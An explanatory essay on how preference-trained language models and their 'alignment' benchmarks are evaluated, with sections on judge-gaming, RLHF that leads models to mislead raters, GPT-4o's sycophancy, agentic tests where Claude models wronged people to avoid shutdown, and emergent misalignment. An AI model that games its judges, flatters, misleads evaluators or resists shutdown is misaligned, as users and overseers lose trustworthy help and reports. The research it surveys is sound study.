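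Suppose a = 0.2, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 0.5 on every question. The raw win rate is then σ(0.66), or 66%, and the length-controlled win rate is σ(0.2), or 55%, so longer answers account for 11 points of the raw rate.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by prompting GPT-4 Turbo to be brief or wordy and comparing those answers with its ordinary ones. The raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. But it corrects only for length, so a judge model biased toward bulleted lists or a confident tone will still favor answers that have them.

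### What Zephyr's scores show

Tunstall and colleagues tested which parts of the training mattered. In this table, "imitation" means supervised fine-tuning on the GPT-3.5 conversations, and "pass" means one run through the preference data.

| Training of Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without imitation | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Imitation only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Imitation, then imitation of the top-rated UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
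| Imitation, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Zephyr: imitation, then three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

The team writes that DPO "gives a large increase in both benchmarks". In the experiment this sentence describes, one pass of DPO improved the MT-Bench score but raised AlpacaEval by 0.4 points, well within its standard error of 1.2. Three passes raised both scores. The model trained only by imitation, the kind the abstract calls unaligned, already won 86% of its AlpacaEval comparisons.

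The abstract also reports that Zephyr scores higher on MT-Bench (7.34 against 6.86) than Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which is ten times larger and was trained on human feedback. On AlpacaEval, which the abstract doesn't mention, Llama 2 Chat scored higher (92.7% against 90.6%), though the gap may be due to chance.

The cause of Zephyr's gains is harder to identify because GPT-4 both rated the training answers and graded the tests. The scores could have risen because Zephyr became more useful to people or because it learned to produce the kind of answers GPT-4 prefers. The Zephyr paper names this as its main limitation, noting that GPT-4 is known to favor models distilled from it and answers that are "verbose, but potentially incorrect".

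One of the paper's samples shows how the two could come apart. When a user wrote "I want you to roast me", the imitation-only model made fun of the user's cooking and taste in music. The DPO model offered "constructive criticism" about time management and communication skills. The second reply is more polite, but the first is closer to what the user asked for. (A single sample can't show how often this happens.)

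The introduction ends with a caveat that is not in the abstract. The team was mainly concerned with "intent alignment of models for helpfulness" and did not consider whether the models produce harmful outputs or illegal advice. Both the imitation-only model and the DPO model wrote a scam text message when asked, though the DPO model added a disclaimer about educational purposes. The team suggests that training on examples of harmful requests would probably help.

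Zephyr scored 57.4 on TruthfulQA, against 44.9 for Llama 2 Chat. But the table gives no score for the base Mistral-7B model or for the imitation-only model, so it doesn't show whether preference training raised or lowered truthfulness.

The phrase "intent alignment for helpfulness" describes the project fairly well if "intent" means GPT-4's estimate of what a user would like. The abstract omits "for helpfulness", which makes its claim broader than what the team tested.

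### LIMA and alignment as format

Five months before Zephyr, *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"; Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used the word for training without preference data. Its 65-billion-parameter Llama model was trained only to imitate 1,000 carefully chosen examples. By Zephyr's definition, such a model is not yet aligned.

Zhou and colleagues are unusually clear about what they mean by "alignment". Their "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" is that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it "the style or format for interacting with users".

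Some of LIMA's results fit the hypothesis well. Its 1,000 examples included no conversations longer than one exchange, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. After the team added 30 dialogues, the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues can't have taught the model much about the world, so they probably showed it how a conversation goes.

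In the main test, crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts, 230 written by members of the team and 70 taken from Reddit. The abstract reports that LIMA's answers were equivalent or preferred to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, so people preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. Against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, the figure was 65%, again including ties. The two models also differ in their pretraining, which weakens this result as evidence against RLHF.

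Zhou and colleagues checked safety only briefly. The training set had 13 full or partial refusals of bad requests. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address. But when a user wanted to slip something into a neighbor's dog's food to keep it quiet, LIMA suggested a sedating medicine and explained how to give it.

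If alignment is mostly format, LIMA's title fairly summarizes its results. But someone who takes "alignment" to include harmlessness would expect more than 6 safe answers out of 10. The dog prompt shows why format isn't enough, since LIMA gave a well-organized, friendly answer when it should have refused.

### SimPO and the leaderboard

The abstract of SimPO (Meng et al.) uses "aligns" only to say that the training reward matches how the model generates text, and otherwise reports benchmark results. The introduction's first sentence uses the word more broadly, saying that learning from human feedback is crucial for aligning models with "human values and intentions" and making them helpful, honest and harmless.

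SimPO simplifies DPO by dropping the reference model. A response's reward is β times its average log-probability per token, and the loss on a pair is

loss = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a margin by which the preferred response should win. Take a preferred response of 100 tokens with a log-probability of −60 and a rejected one of 50 tokens with −50. The rejected response is more likely as a whole, but the preferred one is more likely per token, at −0.6 against −1.0. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the quantity inside σ is 0.3 and the loss is 0.55. Averaging keeps training from having to inflate a response's probability just because it is long.

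The best SimPO model started from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Below are the AlpacaEval 2 results and average answer lengths for this model and three others.

| Model | Length-controlled | Raw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B with SimPO | 72.4% | 65.9% | 1,833 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 55.0% | 46.1% | 1,802 |
| Gemma 2 9B before SimPO | 51.1% | 38.1% | 1,571 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.5% | 29.1% | 1,388 |

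SimPO raised Gemma's raw win rate by 27.8 points and its length-controlled one by 21.3, so the correction attributes roughly a quarter of the gain to longer answers. (SimPO's version of Llama 3, by contrast, wrote slightly shorter answers than the original.)

In the table, a 9-billion-parameter model scores far above GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. On Chatbot Arena, where users write their own prompts and vote, the same model ranked 25th in September 2024, up from 36th, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. People preferred its answers to the original Gemma's, but the Arena result gives no evidence of the lead over much larger models that it had on AlpacaEval.

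The SimPO abstract says that the method "consistently and significantly outperforms existing approaches" and names MT-Bench among the tests. For the models built from Mistral's base model, SimPO beat DPO by 6.4 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, but both scored 7.3 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as judge, and two other methods scored 7.4. For a second Mistral model, a rival method called CPO beat SimPO on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical prompts (22.6% against 21.0%). Which method produces the most "aligned" model can thus depend on the benchmark, even when the judges are closely related GPT-4 models.

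### Testing the tests

In 2024, three studies examined what such scores measure. In one, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Xiaosen Zheng, Tianyu Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that gives the same reply to every question. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 86.5%, 14 points above SimPO's best model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

A judge model receives the question and the answers in a fixed template. The null model's reply imitates that template, so the judge fails to identify which text it should compare. An automatic search then improved the opening of the reply, using public instructions from outside the benchmarks. The attack was designed on the assumption that the test questions were unavailable, and it still worked.

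The null model's result shows that a model can score highly without answering the questions, and that length control doesn't protect against other ways of swaying a judge. This matters even if neither Zephyr nor SimPO cheated. Someone who reads the answers would catch the null model immediately, but a model that has learned through training to exploit the judge's milder weaknesses would be harder to spot, because its answers would look normal.

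Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied those milder weaknesses in *Style Outweighs Substance*. They had judges give an overall verdict and separate ratings for qualities such as correctness, safety and style, then compared the verdicts with results from a large collection of tests with definite answers. The judges' preferences did not correlate with measured safety, world knowledge or instruction-following, and the judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy and safety. The study also found that supervised fine-tuning mattered more than preference optimization for its concrete measures of alignment. Similarly, imitation accounted for most of Zephyr's win rate on AlpacaEval.

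The third study, *Safetywashing* by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), looked for the opposite problem, that safety and alignment benchmarks may measure general ability under another name. The team combined dozens of models' results on standard ability tests into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models. It then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated strongly, including some alignment benchmarks based on chat preferences. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can present ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

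Zephyr's tables give scores for ten open models on both MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.75, where 1 would mean that both tests rank the models identically. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but a test of "intent alignment" that ranks models much as a knowledge test does is at least partly measuring what they know.

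These two criticisms are in tension, because if judges scored only style, their scores should not follow ability so closely. The most likely explanation is that the studies compared different sets of models. A strong model usually gives better answers than a weak one, and the judge scores them higher. Versions of the same model trained by different methods barely differ in knowledge, so style can decide the result. Preference-optimization papers mostly compare versions of the same model.

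### What the judges get right

Developers can reasonably reply that automatic judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, the same level of agreement as between humans. Zhou and colleagues found 78% agreement between GPT-4 and crowdworkers and 82% among crowdworkers, giving half credit when only one of the two judges called a tie. They used only 50 examples, so the 4-point difference could easily be chance.

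A judge like this costs far less than a panel of people and lets a small team compare dozens of training runs. Helpfulness is also part of what users want. A model that gives a clear answer to a question about a recipe does more of what its user intended than one that continues the list of ingredients, and Tunstall and colleagues were right to count that as progress.

But agreement with people on a random sample of answers doesn't show that a judge remains reliable once developers train models to score well with it. In the extreme case, a judge that agrees with people on four out of five ordinary comparisons still gave the null model top scores. Agreement is also of little help where people can't tell a good answer from a confident guess, as with the contract question earlier, because the judge may share their mistake.

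### Papers of 2026

The benchmarks have changed somewhat since those studies. In 2024, Chatbot Arena's operators extended the idea of length control with a "style control" that also accounts for headings, bold text and lists. Arena-Hard's developers released a second version in 2025 with new prompts and newer judges. These changes are sensible, but they correct only for the features the developers identified. Two papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) still use AlpacaEval, and they describe their results quite differently.

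*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) presents its method in the abstract as a way "to enhance model alignment" and reports that it outperforms strong baselines on "diverse alignment benchmarks". The method changes how a DPO-trained model picks each token, without further training. It considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability and picks the one whose probability DPO training multiplied by the largest factor. If DPO raised one token from 0.45 to 0.50 and another from 0.04 to 0.10, the method picks the second because it became 2.5 times as likely.

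In the paper's main table, "alignment" is the score a reward model gives the answers, and the caption reads "Higher values indicate better alignment". The paper also reports AlpacaEval results with GPT-4 as the judge and a study in which 40 people made 502 judgments. This table shows how often each kind of judge preferred the new method's answers to those of four alternatives, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on one preference dataset, Skywork.

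| Alternative | Reward model | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token, before DPO | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Most likely token, after DPO | 72% | 76% | 59% |
| Better of two sampled answers | 74% | 75% | 74% |
| Emulated fine-tuning, a related method | 68% | 73% | 71% |

For three of the four alternatives, the automatic judges' results are close to the human results, which is good evidence that the method produces answers people like. The exception is the second row, which is perhaps the most important comparison because it shows the ordinary way of using a DPO model. Both automatic judges put the new method far ahead there, but people preferred it only 59% of the time. If the human judgments were divided evenly among the four comparisons, each human figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the true advantage in that row may be small.

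The automatic judges also sometimes disagree. On AlpacaEval prompts, for the smallest model trained on another dataset called Nectar, the reward model preferred the new method to ordinary DPO decoding in 84% of comparisons, while GPT-4 preferred it in 44%. Alignment therefore improved greatly by the first measure but got slightly worse by the second. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that better alignment may reduce harmful behavior, but they did not test harmfulness separately.

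Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, use "aligned" more carefully. They mention aligning models with human preferences when they introduce DPO, but they describe their own result as a better trade-off between "generation quality" and general ability. Their method penalizes changes during training in the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses, which is meant to stop both from becoming less likely at once.

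The paper measures generation quality with AlpacaEval 2 and ability with seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, two things that a single "alignment" score would mix. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, ordinary DPO lowered the average ability score by 3.3 points, while the new version raised it by 3.0.

The AlpacaEval claim is less exact. The abstract reports a relative increase of more than 20% for this model, described in the text as the length-controlled gain over DPO. In the table, the score rises from 21.7% to 25.0%, an increase of about 15%. The same table shows that length control can change whether ordinary DPO appears to improve the Llama model. DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 18.8% to 21.7% but lowered its raw win rate from 25.1% to 24.2%.

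Im and colleagues also chose their training settings by the models' scores on the first AlpacaEval. They label those scores as validation results, but the final test, the second AlpacaEval, uses the same 805 questions.

A third paper from 2026 doesn't use a chat benchmark in its main experiments. Liu and colleagues base their claim of "alignment quality" for their proximal version of DPO largely on preference accuracy, measured on only 100 test pairs from each dataset. They write that their two methods "consistently occupy the top two" places, but on Orca, a reasoning dataset, one of the two scored 63% with the medium-sized GPT-2 model, behind DPO (77%) and KTO (65%). On UltraFeedback, the dataset Zephyr was trained on, their best result for the Llama model was 47%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

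## Later experiments on preference-trained models outside the original tests

The papers of 2021 to 2024 mostly tested their models on prompts and with judges similar to those used in training. High scores on these tests might still predict good behaviour elsewhere. Since then, researchers have compared people's approval with known correct answers and have given models software tools to act with. OpenAI has also had to withdraw a model that its test users liked.

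### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge answers whose correctness the researchers already knew. The team measured approval and correctness separately, before and after training.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests (small checks that run a program on a known input) per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed them all. Both models had about 7 billion parameters.

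For the passages, the team tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, it rewarded any solution that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only about 2.4 simple tests per program. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with an evaluator's verdict, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators.

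The evaluators were 35 freelancers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. They judged outputs for 250 questions from each dataset without knowing which model had produced them. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but the evaluators' verdicts did:

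| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In the first row, about half of all answers were wrong. If approval had risen by 23.5 points on all of them, overall approval would have risen by about 12 points, more than the whole observed gain. A developer who tracked only approval would have seen progress when evaluators were missing more mistakes.

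Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either, since the students spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs than on the earlier model's (558 seconds versus 540).

The outputs suggest what went wrong. In an answer about open-access journals, the trained model made up quotations full of economic figures, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason for agreeing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and even incorrect ones could pass every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find.

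Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, seems to have caused the problem.

### Was this ordinary RLHF?

Wen and colleagues present the effect as an unintended result of standard practice. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll dispute this in a post on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the training software had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the passage.

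A model in this position cannot learn to answer correctly, and its reward model can score only how convincing an argument sounds. When Fluri and colleagues reran the original setup with the Chatbot Arena reward, their models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then used a newer Llama model, restored the full passages and made a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but it had stayed near 50% in the original study.

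The critics repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They found that the newer model no longer showed the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, even when they shortened the passages again. The pattern therefore depends on the model or the prompting as well as on the missing text. They found less severe truncation in the programming task, where the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

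*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long text. The second point is partly persuasive, because such raters exist and the earlier contract question relied on one. But the critics are right that the original paper should have mentioned both the shortened inputs and the withheld passage, since readers took the setup for a normal one.

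The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The rerun suggests that preference training can make a model more accurate when the reward model has the necessary information. But the human measurements remain valid. After training, people who could read the passage approved many more wrong answers, and this could not be seen from their approval scores. The study is therefore good evidence that a rise in approval cannot establish a rise in correctness, but poor evidence about how often the two diverge in practice.

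Wen and colleagues also tried to detect incorrect programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when the prompt contained a trigger. On the RLHF model it did little better than guessing. Perhaps there was nothing to detect, since a model can write a program that passes simple tests without internally representing it as wrong.

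### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

Raters can also approve a bad answer because it agrees with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Five AI assistants showed sycophancy across four kinds of writing task. Human preferences probably explain part of the assistants' sycophancy, though the researchers don't claim they explain all of it.

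In April 2025, sycophancy became a problem in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the product's main models, on Friday 25 April and began to withdraw it the following Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company acknowledges that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including for mental health.

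The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's automatic tests. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and none of OpenAI's release checks tested for it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

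Unlike the InstructGPT labelers, these users didn't have to guess what the writer of a prompt wanted. They still favored a model that OpenAI found unacceptable under its own Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A person may enjoy each reply and still be worse off after a month, which a rating of a single reply can't capture.

OpenAI's account is good evidence of which warnings the company had and how it weighed them, but weaker evidence of the cause. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and publishes no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. Fluri and colleagues doubt Wen and colleagues' experiment but accept that optimizing for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. They distinguish this from training on the judgments of hired annotators, who have less reason to reward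 responses that flatter someone else.

We can infer little about the model's goals from the update. If the ratings rewarded agreeableness, successful training would produce a more agreeable model, so the failure was in the reward specification. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and says it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good.

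### From conversation to action

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's preference training did not carry over well from chat to agentic settings. In agentic settings, a model works towards a goal by calling software tools, for example to read and send email, often without a person approving each step.

Their tests put a model in fictional workplaces where it could reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by seriously wronging someone. Models in the Claude 4 family sometimes did so. Anthropic had trained them to be helpful, honest and harmless almost entirely through RLHF on ordinary chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues write that this had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents.

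The researchers concluded that the training had mostly failed to cover these situations, rather than accidentally rewarding such misconduct. They suggest that when a situation is unlike its safety training, the model falls back on patterns from pretraining and continues the scenario as a dramatic story about an AI. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further reinforcement learning also reduced the misconduct, which would be surprising if the rewards were encouraging it.

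The team then trained Sonnet 4 further on different kinds of examples. The table shows the average rate of misconduct across three tests.

| Further training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | about 1% |
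| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

In the second row, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do wrong in situations much like the tests reduced its misconduct by only a third. The team also tried choosing examples by their scores from the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF, which worked even worse. They suspect that the reward model was a poor measure of good conduct in such settings. This is fairly direct evidence that a learned preference score can lose its value outside ordinary chat, though it concerns only one reward model.

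A low score on these tests can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on similar dilemmas and scored almost zero on one of the tests. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios like the test's can hide a problem without solving it.

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, but *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap. It compares models with and without tools under identical prompts and rules. Some models that followed the rules in text broke them when given tools, and some found multi-step ways around them.

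MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had also reported such a split in November 2025, in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. After RLHF on chat-like prompts, the models behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks. The cause was different, because the misbehaviour came from training before RLHF. In both cases, a chat evaluation would have been falsely reassuring.

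### How far training spreads

Despite these failures, the best results in the table above suggest that models can learn more than narrow habits. The advice data contained only conversations in which a user faced a dilemma, yet training on it improved the model's behavior when the model itself faced one and could use tools. This took only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the larger set of direct examples. InstructGPT had shown signs of this kind of generalization in its French answers, but here the team measured it.

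There is also evidence that harmful training on one task can affect a model's behavior on others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to eight selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The team calls this effect "emergent misalignment".

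One control experiment is especially relevant to what "aligned" means. The researchers kept the assistant's insecure code the same but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The broad effect did not appear, even though only the apparent reason for the answers had changed. The researchers hypothesize that the intent the model infers behind the answers affects how the training generalizes. If so, why a model gives an answer has practical consequences, even when the answers are identical.

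In this study, "misaligned" means that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave an answer a high score for harm. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict whether a model would cause harm in practice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same misalignment rate on these eight questions can misbehave in entirely different ways, so a single misalignment rate, like a single win rate, can hide differences between models.

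The effect is also weaker on some questions than others. Betley and colleagues found more harmful answers when the format of the questions resembled that of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured resemblance by comparing the base model's internal activity on each test prompt with its average activity on the training prompts. The greater the difference, the less the training affected the answer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise describe the spread as broad but uneven across questions.

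Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the effect, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and Gong's team controlled for response length. The optimistic findings therefore call for caution too, because an apparent return to good behaviour may partly reflect a change in style.

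*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tested whether good conduct spreads in a similar way. It took a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on examples that followed a written set of principles but left out whole categories of harm. The model became safer in the missing categories too. But the ethical approaches could rank differently on tests less like the training data, so the one that scores best on familiar tests may not be the best elsewhere.

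In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of intended values before alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Someone who inspected only the alignment data, or tested only situations like those in it, could not have predicted this difference.

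### Good behaviour as evidence about goals

A defender of preference training can reasonably argue from this evidence that, if training shapes broad dispositions, good behaviour in many different situations probably comes from a general tendency to help, which is a simpler explanation than a separate habit for each situation. People judge one another in much the same way because they can't observe each other's motives directly.

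The argument works best when the tests separate the possible aims. Take the helpful and approval-seeking assistants from the earlier example. Before a test, an observer has some odds that the model is the helper. Passing the test multiplies those odds by

probability that the helper passes / probability that the approval-seeker passes

Suppose the helper always passes and the approval-seeker passes 80% of the time, independently in each kind of situation. Passing 20 tests, each in a different kind of situation, then multiplies the odds that a model is the helper by (1/0.8)^20, or about 87. But if all 20 results depend on the same thing, such as whether the model can detect that someone is checking, passing them all multiplies the odds by only 1.25, the same as passing one. If both assistants would always pass, passing any number of tests leaves the odds unchanged.

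It can be hard to know which case applies, because a model may not distinguish between situations that look different to a researcher. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before the original workplace scenarios appeared, so the pretraining data could not have described them. The models could still have recognized the scenarios as fiction. That would also weaken the bad results as evidence about goals, since a model that continues a dramatic story may not be pursuing a goal of its own.

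Under Leike's behavioural definition, a model that behaves well across a wide range of situations counts as aligned. Christiano's definition concerns what the system is trying to do, which has to be inferred from its behaviour, and broad testing can make that inference more or less plausible. Kutasov and colleagues don't draw that inference from Opus 4.5's score of 0% on their misconduct tests, and they say they can't rule out situations in which it would take harmful action on its own.

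The win rates in the original papers can't support even a cautious version of this step, as the example of the two assistants showed. They can't support the opposite conclusion either, and none of the later experiments shows that preference-trained models in general have bad goals.

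## Announcements, press reports and system cards

Most people who hear that a model is "aligned" get the word not from the paper behind it but from a company's announcement, a news report or a system card, the document a laboratory publishes with a model to report its safety and capability tests. InstructGPT is a good example because several news outlets covered it at once, and most had to explain "alignment" to readers new to the term.

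### OpenAI's announcement

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022. The paper's title begins with "Training language models to follow instructions", but the company called its post "Aligning language models to follow instructions". Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, who wrote the post, also co-wrote the paper.

In the post, OpenAI explains that GPT-3 learned to predict web text rather than to safely do what a user wants, and concludes that such models "aren't aligned with their users". It presents RLHF as a way to make them "safer, more helpful, and more aligned". Alignment looks like a third quality here, alongside safety and helpfulness, but OpenAI reports no separate measurement of it. Its evidence is the labelers' preferences and the tests of truthfulness, toxicity and appropriateness.

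The post is more cautious than the abstract on some points. It describes "small decreases" in toxic output, where the abstract has "reductions". It warns that feedback from OpenAI's labelers and researchers doesn't guarantee alignment with any broader group, and that following the average labeler may not be desirable. For example, when a text mainly affects a minority group, OpenAI thinks that group's preferences should count for more. The post also calls the models "far from fully aligned or fully safe", which is franker than the paper's "neither fully aligned nor fully safe".

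Other passages claim more than the results show. Near the top, OpenAI writes that it doesn't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities, but further down it concedes an alignment tax, and InstructGPT still lagged on some public tests. At the end, it credits its techniques with "significantly improving the alignment of general-purpose AI systems with human intentions", though those intentions were what contractors had inferred from the prompts of OpenAI's own customers.

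According to a footnote, customers were getting updated models that OpenAI had trained on the same feedback, using a slightly different method it had not yet published. The reported results may therefore not describe the product exactly.

### Could reporters read the paper?

Ouyang and colleagues submitted the InstructGPT paper to the preprint server arXiv on 4 March 2022, more than a month after the announcement. If reporters had only the blog post, it would be unfair to blame them for leaving out the paper's caveats.

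But the reporters almost certainly had a version of the paper. Axios, in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), reported that OpenAI had posted the paper on its site that day. Other reports include details that aren't in OpenAI's post. Tech Brew, in *Meet InstructGPT, OpenAI’s answer to complaints about toxic language and misinformation*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the models show "small improvements in toxicity over GPT-3, but not bias". The paper compares the models' bias, but the post doesn't. VentureBeat mentions that InstructGPT has trouble with requests that combine several conditions, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, which isn't in the post either. The January version of the paper may have differed from the March one, so reporters may not have seen every caveat in its later wording.

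### How the press explained the word

Jeremy Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022) defines the problem as the difficulty of making sure that an AI system does what humans want. Kahn notes that this gets harder as systems become more capable, and explains that OpenAI cares about it because the company wants to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. He then uses the plural "these alignment problems" for GPT-3's faults, such as ignoring the request, making things up and writing racist text, and reports progress on them.

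The plural is accurate, because InstructGPT did reduce some of those faults. But Kahn's headline and closing paragraph are about the single, capitalized problem, and the experiments provide little evidence about controlling a system more capable than its raters. Kahn reports Leike's view that InstructGPT hasn't completely solved the problem, can still write toxic or false text, and might be easy to use for racist or sexist purposes. But Kahn himself calls the new version "safer and more trustworthy". He also describes InstructGPT as much smaller than GPT-3, with 1.5 billion parameters, but the smallest version had 1.3 billion and the largest was the same size as GPT-3.

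Axios has a more modest headline and a stricter definition. It describes "aligned" AI as aiming to be more honest and less toxic, biased or inappropriate. It then reports that InstructGPT is slightly less toxic "but not less biased" than GPT-3, so the model did not improve on one of those four criteria. It also repeats OpenAI's phrase "far from fully aligned". This is a fair account of the results for a very short report.

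Axios is less exact about what was wrong with GPT-3. Both Axios and Kahn use Leike's example of asking the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Kahn writes that GPT-3 might respond with similar requests, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old. Axios writes that it might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Kahn's description fits the paper's samples better, since GPT-3 often continued a prompt as if it were the start of a list. Axios's readers could easily conclude that the model had tried to answer but changed the subject.

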